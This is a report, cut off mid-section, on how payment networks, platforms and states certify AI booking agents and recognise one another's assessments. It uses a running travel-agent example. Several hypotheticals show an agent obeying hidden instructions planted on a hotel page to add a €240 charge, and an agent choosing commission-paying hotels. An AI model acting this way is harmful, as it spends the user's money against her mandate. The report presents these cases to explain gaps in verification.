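# Mutual recognition of AI agent certification by payment networks, platforms and states

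## What it means to certify an agent and to recognise a certificate

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a person or organisation, such as searching, booking, buying and paying, whereas a chatbot only advises. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and answers for it. Before an agent can spend anyone's money, it has to get past gatekeepers, which are the payment networks, online platforms and governments that can admit or refuse it. Each may want evidence that the agent is safe to deal with. One form of evidence is a certificate, which is a statement, made after an assessment, that an agent or its operator meets stated requirements. Under mutual recognition, gatekeepers accept one another's assessments in place of their own. Governments already do this for some machinery and toys, but the practice has barely begun for agents. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance,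 the industry body behind passkeys, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already book travel and complete purchases. He cites estimates that they could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions by 2030.

The following example and its figures are invented. Wayfare is an agent that books trips. A customer, Ana, tells it that she wants to be in Vienna from Thursday to Sunday and will pay up to €900. Wayfare finds a flight and a hotel, pays for both and sends her the confirmations. To do this for customers in two countries, its operator needs six approvals. Two come from card networks, because some customers use one network's cards and some use the other's. Two more come from a digital wallet and an online marketplace where most of the hotels list their rooms, each with its own admission process. The last two come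 from the state where the operator has its office and a second state where it sells.

All six can run their own checks, with their own forms and fees. Many of their questions will sound alike but may not be asking the same thing, depending on what each wants to know.

### Four claims about one agent

A certificate for Wayfare might only identify its operator as a registered company with directors, a bank account and an address for legal letters. The payment industry calls its checks on agents "know-your-agent", or KYA, after the know-your-customer checks that banks run on people, and both start with identity. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a business forum in September 2026 that a financial firm needs to know who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

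Who authorised the agent is a separate question. It concerns the mandate, which is the authority a user gives an agent, with its limits. Ana's mandate covers a trip to Vienna from Thursday to Sunday for up to €900. She gives a new mandate for every trip, so a certifier can't examine it in advance. The certifier can instead check whether Wayfare records what Ana agreed to, whether a hotel or a bank can verify that record, and whether she can withdraw her permission.

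Another question is whether the software is secure against outsiders. They might steal the keys Wayfare uses to sign its payments, or plant instructions on a web page that Wayfare reads and then obeys, an attack known as prompt injection.

Behaviour is what the agent does when nobody is attacking it. An agent with no security flaws may still misread a request, invent a booking reference or pick the hotel that pays the highest commission.

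Bian's questions leave out security and behaviour. For agent payments, Shikiar requires verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorisation, and accountability with the power to revoke. These requirements also mostly leave out security and behaviour. The omissions matter because an agent can prove its identity and authority without being secure or behaving properly, as the ways Wayfare can go wrong show.

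Suppose the operator's documents are all valid. A fraudster hides text on a hotel's page instructing any agent that reads it to add a "protection package" for €240, and Wayfare adds it. The gatekeepers' information about the operator is still accurate. They can use it to find out whom to call afterwards, which is valuable, but they could not have predicted from it that the software would follow the hidden instruction.

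Now suppose that nobody attacks Wayfare and that Ana signed her mandate with a key only she holds. Wayfare books her a flight to Washington and a hotel in Vienna, Virginia, for €860. The signature is valid and the price is under the cap. The card network can verify that Ana authorised a trip to Vienna, but it cannot tell from the signature that Wayfare booked the wrong Vienna.

Good behaviour proves just as little about the other claims. A copy of Wayfare's software run from another account books trips as well as the original, while its new owner collects the card numbers. A thief with Ana's unlocked phone can have the real Wayfare correctly book a holiday she never asked for.

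*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the general point that present methods authenticate a container, such as a digital token or a signed file, but not its content: the trained model, the operator's standing instructions, or the purpose of the agent's next action. An agent with flawless credentials can therefore exceed its mandate moments after a gatekeeper admits it. The paper is a survey of about 80 sources rather than an experiment, so it shows that this gap exists but not how often agents exceed their mandates because of it. It also describes a partial remedy, a credential containing a digital fingerprint of the model and the software version, which becomes invalid if the model changes. A gatekeeper could then be sure that it was dealing with the same Wayfare that the certifier had tested, but not whether someone was manipulating Wayfare at the time.

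Behaviour is also hard to certify because agents are probabilistic. Gordon cites an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note which observes that the same request to an agent can produce different answers, while payment systems have to give the same answer every time. A test of behaviour therefore produces an uncertain failure rate, rather than the yes or no that a company register gives. Suppose a certifier has Wayfare make 300 test bookings and finds no serious error (an assumed figure, like the others). An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 bookings without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. So the certifier can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and even that assumes that the test bookings are independent of one another and resemble real ones. At 50,000 bookings a month, a 1% failure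 rate would mean 500 spoiled trips. Gatekeepers who have read the same test report may disagree about whether that is tolerable.

### From a written requirement to an accredited certifier

Certification has a settled vocabulary, which comes mostly from two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) bases assessment on a "specified requirement", a need or expectation that somebody has stated. Nobody can assess whether Wayfare is trustworthy until someone has written down what would count as trustworthy, for instance that the agent must never complete a purchase above the user's limit. Such requirements usually appear in a standard, a regulation or a network's rulebook.

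Assessment shows whether something meets the requirement. For Wayfare, it might consist of test bookings, an audit of how the operator handles its keys, or both. Somebody then reviews the evidence, decides, and issues a statement of conformity. The statement applies only within its scope, so one for hotel bookings does not cover flights. ISO/IEC caution that the statement is an assurance and does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. If Wayfare overspends while holding a valid certificate, Ana needs some other ground, such as a contract or a statute, to get her money back.

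The certifier is the body that does the assessment, which trade law calls a conformity assessment body. It is usually not the body that wrote the standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page explains that ISO does not certify anything itself and refers applicants to outside firms. Certifiers are in turn checked by an accreditation body. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of assessment. It does not carry over to other kinds, so a laboratory accredited to test the paint on toys has not shown that it can test software agents. Each EU member state has one national accreditation body, which its government officially recognises. These bodies belong to an association called European Accreditation, which has 50 members.

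The chain has to end in some kind of authority. ISO/IEC allow that an accreditation body's authority may come from government, contracts or acceptance in the market. This matters for agents because four of Wayfare's six gatekeepers are private companies, which could appoint an accreditation body by contract without waiting for any state to act.

Who assesses an agent matters as much as what they assess. The weakest form of assessment is a self-declaration, in which the operator assesses its own agent and publishes the result. Many agents already have one. Under Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and talk to each other, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its name, its skills and how to connect to it. The operator can sign the card so that others can detect any alteration and trace the card to the key that signed it. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, no outsider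 has confirmed what is on the card, and a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes. An assessment by a consultant who acts for the operator and under its control still counts as the operator's own.

Assessment by a customer is different, because the customer stands to lose if the answer is wrong. The standards call this second-party assessment and define the customer broadly, as anyone who has an interest in using the thing being assessed or who represents such users. ISO/IEC include both purchasers and regulators. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Strictly speaking, only a third party's statement is a certification, and the standards' vocabulary has no term for a customer's statement.

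On this reading, most of Wayfare's six approvals are not certifications. A card network that vets agents before letting them use its own payment system is acting much like a customer, and so is a regulator that does its own vetting. In everyday speech people also call a network's approval a certificate, which does no harm as long as everyone remembers who did the checking and for whom. A customer checks for its own risks, so the card network will look hardest at fraud, while the marketplace may care more about cancelled rooms and angry hotels. Either check may be excellent and still leave out what the next gatekeeper most needs to know.

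The requirements need not differ, whoever applies them. Under the "neutrality principle" in guidance available from ANSI, the American standards institute, drafters of international standards must write them so that a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body could apply them. One set of rules for booking agents could serve Wayfare's operator, the wallet's risk team and an outside laboratory, though their results would not deserve equal trust.

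### Accepting someone else's check

The entry *recognition* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines recognition as acknowledging that an assessment result from another person or body is valid. A toy maker who wants to sell in several countries has the same problem as Wayfare, and toys illustrate every form of the solution.

Mutual recognition means that each of two or more gatekeepers accepts the others' assessments in place of its own. The EU and Switzerland have an agreement of this kind, and the OECD lists toys among the goods it covers. Under Article 1, as published in the EU's law database (EUR-Lex, 2017), each side accepts certificates from the other's recognised certifiers showing that a product meets the accepting side's requirements. A Swiss laboratory can therefore test a doll against the EU's rules, and the EU will accept its certificate. The Swiss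 authorities vouch for the laboratory by formally designating it, and may require it to be accredited first, according to SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's trade and economic policy office.

Unilateral recognition means accepting another party's certificate without getting anything in return. For example, Great Britain allows a toy onto its market with either the British UKCA mark or the EU's CE mark, according to the government's guidance *Product regulations by sector and current approaches to product marking* (2026). In Northern Ireland, where EU rules on manufactured goods apply, the UKCA mark alone is not enough. A gatekeeper that grants recognition unilaterally can also reconsider it without the other party's agreement. SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms* describes a consultation on, among other things, the costs and benefits of continuing to recognise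 the EU's toy requirements.

Harmonisation means that gatekeepers adopt the same requirements; it does not concern how they check them. The EU's toy safety law, for example, applies in all member states, so a doll must meet the same requirements in Lisbon and Helsinki.

Recognition and harmonisation can each exist without the other. Two card networks could adopt identical rules for agents and still each insist on doing their own tests. Conversely, the Swiss laboratory can work to EU rules whether or not Switzerland has the same ones. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* treats harmonisation and recognition as separate duties. It requires governments to base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. It also requires them to accept other countries' assessment results whenever possible, even where the procedures differ, provided they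 are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. Under the agreement, accreditation counts as a sign that a foreign certifier is competent.

ISO/IEC's *Arrangements for the recognition and acceptance of conformity assessment results* (2002) distinguishes recognition, in which members of a group acknowledge that each other's results come from competent and equivalent procedures, from acceptance, in which they also use those results. Only acceptance saves the operator any work, because a wallet could recognise that a card network tests agents properly and still test Wayfare again. The framework that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began to develop in September 2026 could involve either one, since it aims to cut duplicate identity checks while "preserving each network's own verification and decisioning processes", according to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard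 and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026). Acceptance does not guarantee admission, since a marketplace may accept the network's test results and still turn Wayfare away because it does not want booking agents.

### Which claims can travel

Gatekeepers need to decide which of the four claims about Wayfare they can safely accept from one another, and on what conditions. The answer need not be the same for all four. The operator's registration is the same fact for all six gatekeepers. Ana's mandate covers one trip, and must be sent again with each payment in a form the recipient can verify. A security test holds for the version the certifier tested, until the operator changes the software or someone finds a new attack. A claim about behaviour also depends on the version, as well as on what the gatekeeper counts as bad. The marketplace may not mind a wrong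 date that the hotel lets Ana change for free, while a consumer regulator may want to know why Wayfare keeps choosing hotels that pay it commission.

Whatever the claim, the receiving gatekeeper has to know which requirement the certifier tested against, have grounds for trusting the certifier, and be able to find out whether the result is still true. If the wallet lets Wayfare in because of a card network's check and that check was poor, somebody has to pay for the hotel in Virginia.

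## Comparing what payment networks and platforms check

Wayfare can fail before it reaches a payment page. Hotels and shops have spent years blocking automated visitors, many of which come to copy prices or test stolen card numbers, and a booking agent looks much like them. When Visa (2025) launched its scheme for agents, it cited a 4,700% surge in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites. Shops needed a way to tell the agents they wanted from other bots, and the payment networks offered one.

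### Recognising an agent at a website's door

Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard for signing web requests. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Each time Wayfare requests a page, it writes certain details of the request, such as the site's address and the time, into a line of text and signs that text with the private key. The website rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone altered those details on the way or signed them without the private key.

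Most shops can leave this to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are among the payment companies working with Cloudflare on this. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2025), promises merchants that they can verify agents this way without deploying new code.

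A valid signature shows only that the request came from whoever holds the key, and a fraudster can make a key as easily as Wayfare's operator can. So someone has to keep a list of keys and the operators behind them. Cloudflare and similar companies keep lists of verified bots, which let a website distinguish, for example, a real search engine's crawler from an impostor using its name. Being listed is mostly evidence of identity. It gives a hotel little reason to trust an agent with a customer's card, so the payment networks keep their own lists.

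### Getting onto a payment network's list

Visa's scheme builds on the same kind of signature. Visa approves agents and keeps a registry of them. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), Wayfare's signature also covers whether the agent is browsing or paying, and it can be used only once, on one page of one merchant's site. Someone who intercepts Wayfare's request to a hotel therefore cannot replay it at a jeweller's.

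According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent declares that it is a trusted agent and what it intends to do, indicates whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and can add payment details. The merchant, or its content delivery network, then checks the signature against Visa's registry.

It is harder to find out how an agent gets into the registry. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the official rulebook as a guide to recognising a Visa-approved agent, covering the cryptography, the signature fields and how to validate an agent's intent. It does not explain what Visa examines before approving an agent. A hotel can accept this because it already relies on Visa for much else, but a rival network or a regulator would want to know what the approval means before giving up its own check.

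Visa also tells merchants that the signature lets them verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. But the signature comes from the agent's key. If Wayfare sends a hotel a signed request to pay on Ana's behalf, the signature proves only that Wayfare made the request. The hotel's reason for believing that Ana agreed is that Visa approved Wayfare.

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, similarly registers and verifies each agent before letting it transact. The agent then pays with "agentic tokens", which replace the card number and make each payment traceable to the agent. Wayfare can enter a code based on the token in the ordinary card fields at a hotel's checkout, so the hotel needs no new payment page. Merchants willing to do more technical work can also receive data on what the customer intended: the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. Fourez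 suggests merchants could use this record in disputes. Like Visa's developer pages, his account leaves out what the verification involves.

Ant International's version is for digital wallets. Its Alipay+ service connects merchants to more than 50 wallets and banking apps, and its Agentic Mobile Protocol lets agents pay from them. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* tells wallet providers that Alipay+ registers, authenticates and validates every agent before it can access a wallet. Ana would link Wayfare to her wallet once, set her limits and approve them with a passkey, a sign-in key stored on her phone. After that, Wayfare could pay without asking her, and Alipay+ would enforce her limits on each payment.

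Unlike the two card networks, Ant International has described a check that continues after admission. Its Agent Trust Rating is a changing risk score that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. With a low rating, for example, Wayfare might have to ask Ana before paying for a hotel instead of paying by itself. Ant has made the protocol open source, but it describes the rating as proprietary, and its launch announcement does not disclose what goes into the score. Another wallet could therefore use Ant's protocol without being able to tell why Ant trusts Wayfare.

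Unilateral recognition is already common in these schemes. A hotel that lets in any agent on Visa's registry is relying on Visa's check, and Fourez expects millions of merchants to do the same with Mastercard's approvals. This works because a small hotel cannot vet agents itself and already depends on the network. The same reasoning does not apply between Visa, Mastercard and Ant, because each can do its own vetting and has its own list of approved agents to protect.

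### Carrying the user's permission

Approval of the agent doesn't establish what Ana allowed it to do on this trip. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common way to record this. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that it uses two signed records, a checkout mandate for what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate for how she wants to pay. Both can start as "open", containing only her conditions, such as a budget, and become "closed" once there is a specific basket and price.

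AP2 is a protocol, and Google does not use it to vet agents. Any agent, even a badly designed one, could produce a well-formed AP2 mandate.

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to prove that a mandate is genuine. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), links up to three layers of signed credentials. A credential provider, which could be the user's bank, signs a credential that ties her card to a key on her device. She uses that key to sign her instructions to the agent, and the agent then signs the purchase it has made under those instructions. Anyone checking the purchase can follow the signatures back from the agent to the user and then to the credential provider. The hotel therefore gets a signature from Ana herself.

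The format also hides what a recipient does not need to see. The hotel can check that Wayfare had permission to buy the room without learning everything that Ana's bank knows about the payment.

There are two modes. In the immediate mode, the user reviews and signs the final basket and price, and the agent only passes them on. In the autonomous mode, the user signs limits and the agent decides within them. Mastercard's example is a request for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop.

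### One booking, from registration to payment

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay. Put together, the published designs would take an autonomous hotel booking with Ana's Mastercard through these steps:

1. Wayfare's operator registers the agent with Mastercard, which verifies it and enables it to use agentic tokens. Separately, Ana's bank signs the credential that ties her card to her phone. That credential lasts about a year.
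2. Ana asks for a trip to Vienna for up to €900. Her phone signs these limits together with Wayfare's public key, so that no other agent can use them. In AP2's terms the mandates are now open. They last between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. Wayfare visits the hotel's website with a signed request. The content delivery network recognises the key and lets it in.
4. Wayfare chooses a room and signs two statements, each valid for about five minutes. The hotel receives the one that lists what Wayfare is buying, and the card network receives the one with the amount and the card. A matching code in both prevents Wayfare from showing the hotel one purchase and the network another. The mandates are now closed.
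5. The hotel and the network check the signatures. They can also compare the amount and the payee with Ana's limits automatically.
6. The payment goes to Ana's bank, which approves or refuses it as it would any other.

If the customer paid with a Visa card, the hotel would look for Wayfare in Visa's registry, so the operator would also have needed Visa's approval. If the customer paid with an Alipay+ wallet, the operator would have needed Ant's approval. The trip, the agent and the customer would be the same in all three cases.

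An accident like those in the previous section could pass every automatic check on amount and payee. If the flight costs €310 and the room €340 (assumed prices), and hidden text on the hotel's page leads Wayfare to add the €240 "protection package", the total is €890. Wayfare has a genuine mandate, the hotel is a permitted payee and the price is within the limit. However, Verifiable Intent lets users restrict which items an agent may buy. If Ana had allowed only a flight and a room, that could stop the package, as long as the hotel listed it as a separate item instead of including it in the room price.

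The booking in Vienna, Virginia, is harder to catch. Mastercard's specification separates limits that software can enforce, such as amount, payee and merchant, from descriptions like a product's name, colour or size, which it treats as background information. A destination seems closer to a description. Ana's signed request for Vienna, Austria, would be good evidence in a dispute, but might not block the payment. The immediate mode would have given her a chance to notice the mistake, but she would have had to check the booking herself. In *Mastercard Just Proved the Behavioral Trust Gap Is Real (§9.2 Says So)*, the blogger Pico reads the specification as openly leaving trust in an agent's behaviour unsolved. That reading fits what the format can do, though the title makes too much of a sensible choice of scope.

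Signed mandates have another weakness when a purchase has several parts. Suppose instead that Wayfare pays €520 for the flight with Ana's Mastercard and €450 for the hotel from her Alipay+ wallet. Each payment is under the €900 limit, but the total is €970. Neither Mastercard nor Ant can detect the overspend unless someone keeps a running total that both can consult.

EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has proposed such a record for card payments. EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework on 1 September for "Intent Services", which would let payment companies register, look up and update a user's permission. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with a grocery budget of $300 a month. Three purchases may fit within the budget and a fourth exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Adoption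 is voluntary, and comments on the draft closed on 30 September. EMVCo was still developing the framework in early October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The framework covers only cards, so it would not by itself catch Ana's €970 trip.

### Store review and independent certificates

If Wayfare has a phone app, its operator also has to satisfy an app store. Before listing an app, Apple and Google look at the developer's identity and how the app behaves. But the model that makes Wayfare's decisions runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. If a store reviewer tried three bookings in March, a card network could learn little from them about the bookings Wayfare makes in June. Stores that list agents instead of apps have the same problem.

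A store listing doesn't oblige any website to admit the agent, either. The marketplace where Wayfare finds its hotels can apply its own terms and block even an agent with a valid signature and a network's approval. Ag

 operators and platforms have already gone to court over such blocks.

The checks described so far all come from gatekeepers or the companies that serve them. AIUC-1 is an attempt at something closer to certification in the strict sense, in which an independent body assesses the agent against a published standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines agent standards with insurance, created AIUC-1. The standard's requirements cover security, safety and reliability, among other subjects, so they include the two claims that the payment schemes cover least.

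In September 2026 Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, added AIUC-1 to its product. The company presents this as a better path to an independent audit, so an operator that uses the software still needs the audit.

No payment network appears to accept an AIUC-1 certificate in place of its own vetting. Visa's developer pages, Mastercard's account of Agent Pay and Ant's description of its wallet checks do not mention the certificate, and all three describe the network handling admission itself. For now the certificate is more useful for persuading a company to buy an agent than for getting the agent admitted to a network or platform. This is a pity, because an independent assessor has no admission list to protect, and two networks that distrust each other's motives might accept its report more readily than a competitor's approval.

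### Where the checks overlap

The table compares the schemes against the four claims about an agent. "Messages only" means that a scheme protects requests or payment details from theft or alteration, but its public description mentions no test of whether an outsider could hijack the agent. "Not stated" means that the description mentions no check of that claim.

| Scheme | Identity of agent and operator | User's mandate | Security | Behaviour | Who can rely on it |
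|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves and lists the agent | Agent signs its purpose | Messages only | Not stated | Merchants and their content delivery networks |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard registers and verifies the agent | Basket, limit and duration | Messages only | Not stated | Merchants that take Mastercard |
| Verifiable Intent | Ties the agent's key to a user, without vetting the operator | User signs her limits | Messages only | Shows whether a purchase stayed within enforceable limits | Merchants, networks and banks |
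| Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol | Ant registers and validates the agent | User sets limits with a passkey | Messages only | Agent Trust Rating, by an undisclosed method | Wallets connected to Alipay+ |
| AP2 | No vetting | Checkout and payment mandates | Messages only | No | Any company that adopts it |
| Web Bot Auth | Ties a request to a key | No | Messages only | No | Any website |
| App store review | Developer's account | No | Some, for the app submitted | Some, for the app submitted | The store and its users |
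| AIUC-1 | Not its main purpose | Not for individual purchases | Yes | Yes | Anyone who chooses to; apparently no payment network yet |

The clearest duplication is in the identity column. Visa, Mastercard and Ant each establish who is behind Wayfare, and each gets the same answer. If recognition saves anyone work soon, it will probably be on identity checks.

The checks on mandates also overlap. Each trip has its own mandate, so the networks have no earlier check to accept from one another. They can, however, agree on how to write a mandate, so that the operator does not have to build the same function three times. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are compatible by design and already go some way towards this.

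The payment schemes have published least about security and behaviour, the areas where both of Wayfare's accidents happened. The networks may well test agents more thoroughly than they disclose, but a gatekeeper can't rely on a test without knowing what it covers. Sharing an approval also doesn't make up for tests that nobody has done.

### The plan by Ant, Mastercard and Visa

On 10 September 2026 the three companies announced that they had begun work on a know-your-agent framework that would cover both cards and wallets. Ant had already been among the first to pilot agent payments by card with both networks, and Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* lists it among Visa's twelve launch partners. The announcement on Business Wire divides the plan into three parts.

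Operator traceability would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation across all the networks, which would address the duplication in the identity column. If Wayfare started making strange payments, every network would know whom to contact.

The part on shared certification requirements is more ambitious. It would harmonise certification by having each agent assessed against security and behavioural requirements, two subjects that the existing schemes cover in little detail. The companies do not say who would assess the agents or promise that one network would accept a pass from another.

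Continuous monitoring would combine identity and transaction signals to keep assessments up to date. It could be more informative than any test before admission, because it would use real purchases. However, Visa sees what Wayfare does with Visa cards and Ant sees what it does with wallets, so each would monitor only part of Wayfare's conduct unless they pooled their data. The companies leave open whether they would do so.

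All this is subject to the condition that each network will keep its own verification and decisions. Yet on the same occasion, Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need separate registration with the two card networks, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

Taken literally, Yang is describing acceptance, in which Visa and Mastercard admit Wayfare because Ant has registered it. This is hard to reconcile with networks that keep their own verification. A more modest reading fits both statements. Wayfare's operator would file its company documents once, the file would go to all three networks, and each would then decide for itself whether to admit the agent.

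The announcement's wording favours the modest reading. It mentions a saving in "duplicative agent identity verification efforts", but not in tests of security or behaviour. Yang's example also runs in one direction, from Ant to the card networks. The recognition would be mutual only with a matching promise about agents that register first with Visa or Mastercard.

The plan would directly help with at most three of Wayfare's six approvals: the two from card networks and the one from a wallet. The companies also want it to be useful to marketplaces, but no marketplace is a party to it. Governments aren't parties either, although the joint work in Singapore will go through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the country's central bank, and build on SAFR, a Singaporean framework for safeguards on financial agents while they run.

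The companies said their next step was to explore ways to work towards common principles, but their announcement contained no specification, governing body or timetable, and they do not appear to have announced any of these by early December 2026. Twelve weeks is a short time to reconcile three payment systems, so the lack of news isn't evidence of failure. Still, an operator planning a launch for next spring should budget for three separate registrations.

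### A shared format and a shared judgement

The FIDO Alliance has been working on a related problem for longer. On 28 April 2026 it announced a working group on authentication for agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It also assigned its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, to write specifications for purchases by agents. Google contributed AP2 as a starting point and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent.

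Between them, the groups are to work out how a user can instruct an agent securely, how a website can confirm that an agent is acting for a real user, and how an agent can buy things within the user's limits. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as under development. The alliance has since released working documents for digital wallets, but it does not appear to have published a finished specification for agents by December. Its chief executive, Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum article in September that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction.

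Even if FIDO succeeds and every network, wallet and shop can read the same signed message about Wayfare, they may still disagree about whether to let Wayfare in.

Passports show the difference. Nearly every country issues them in a standard layout that border machines anywhere can read. The layout does not settle whether a border officer should trust the issuing authority or let the holder in. Countries decide those questions separately, and sometimes decide them differently for two people whose passports are equally readable.

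The Verifiable Intent specification covers the credentials and how to check them, but not how credential providers enrol or how to settle disputes. A hotel can therefore confirm that a provider vouched for Ana's key, but it needs some other basis for trusting that provider. Someone has to draw up a list of acceptable providers, and two gatekeepers using the same format could draw up different lists.

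The same caution applies to a certificate from FIDO. Shikiar points out that standards are worth little without consistent implementation, and that FIDO's certification programmes check whether products meet its specifications. A FIDO test could establish that Wayfare signs and reads mandates correctly. Every gatekeeper could accept that result, since a correctly formed signature is correct for all of them. But Wayfare could hold the certificate, sign every mandate correctly and still book travel to the wrong Vienna.

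A shared format is still worth having, partly because gatekeepers can agree on it without giving up control. The alternative is for each company to build its own system, and there are already signs of this. In the FIDO announcement, American Express welcomed common standards but also promised to keep developing its own kit for agent payments. Kaushik warns that, without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways. If a €900 limit included taxes in one system and excluded them in another, it would cause problems even between gatekeepers that trusted each other completely.

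EMVCo may extend the format. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, jointly own EMVCo. Ant is not an owner. EMVCo is considering a later publication on know-your-agent data, which could give payment companies a standard way to identify the agent in a transaction and pass on relevant facts about it, such as whether Wayfare had passed a test of its behaviour. To act on that result, a bank would need to know how many bookings the tester tried, what counted as a serious error and how many errors were too many. EMVCo can provide the message field for the result, but the test requirements would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the shared certification requirements that Ant, Mastercard and Visa have promised.

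## Comparing what states require and whose assessments they accept

States could publish a list of requirements for agents and give a body the authority to test for them, which payment companies have so far only promised. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act specifies which AI systems need an outside certifier and when a certifier from another country is acceptable. But most of the Act does not apply to a travel-booking agent, and most of what other governments have written about agents is standards or guidance.

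### Who assesses an AI system in the EU

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for systems it calls "high-risk", and leaves the rest with light duties or none. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that only high-risk systems need an assessment before they go on sale. Its four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body.

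A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under its own safety law. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement.

Booking holidays is not on the list and Wayfare is not part of a lift, so nobody has to assess it under the Act. Its operator's main duty is probably to tell Ana that she is dealing with an AI, under transparency rules that Otsuka and colleagues say take effect in August 2026. The operator would still have this duty if it moved abroad. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers in other countries if people in the EU use their system's output. The two state approvals in the Wayfare example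 are therefore more likely to be ordinary ones, such as a licence to sell travel, than AI certificates.

Even a high-risk system often doesn't need an outside certifier. Suppose Wayfare's operator also sold software that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the list, so the software would be high-risk, but the operator would assess it itself and issue a self-declaration backed by fines. Self-assessment applies in seven of the eight areas on the list, including employment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rule with a summary. The operator would check its own quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the software). It would then compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, a step set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

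The eighth area is biometrics. A company that sells face recognition may assess itself only if it has fully applied "harmonised standards" or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed as a way to satisfy the law.

A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has appointed to carry out the assessments an EU law requires. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states of the appointment. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its technical competence. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out that, for biometrics, the notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and quality management system and then monitors that system.

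AI inside a product is assessed under that product's existing procedure. In an article published on 17 July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that they differ considerably. Several include no audit of the provider's quality management, so two certificates under the same AI Act could rest on different examinations. A week after the article appeared, the EU published amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that add the missing audit and the surveillance that goes with it.

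Another of their criticisms still holds, which is that adding AI to a product that didn't previously need an outside assessment does not make it high-risk under the Act, even if its safety depends on the AI. The Act relies on earlier judgements about risk, which legislators often made without AI in mind. A gatekeeper in another country should therefore be careful about inferring that something is safe because the EU requires no certificate for it. Wayfare's agent needs no certificate only because the EU has not put holiday bookings on its list, and no official has examined the agent and found it safe.

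None of the high-risk assessments is compulsory yet. The July amendments postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The EU said it postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and carry out assessments.

The amendments also recognise that testing agents may take a separate skill, an early sign that certifiers for agents may emerge. A body that wants to become a notified body must say which types of AI it can assess, using a list of codes. One code covers emerging technologies that have no code of their own, "including Agentic AI". Because that code covers other technologies too, a designation under it would not by itself show that the certifier understands agents.

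### When a foreign certifier will do

Under *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, a certifier from outside the EU can do a notified body's work if the EU has concluded an agreement with the certifier's country and the certifier either meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the European Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

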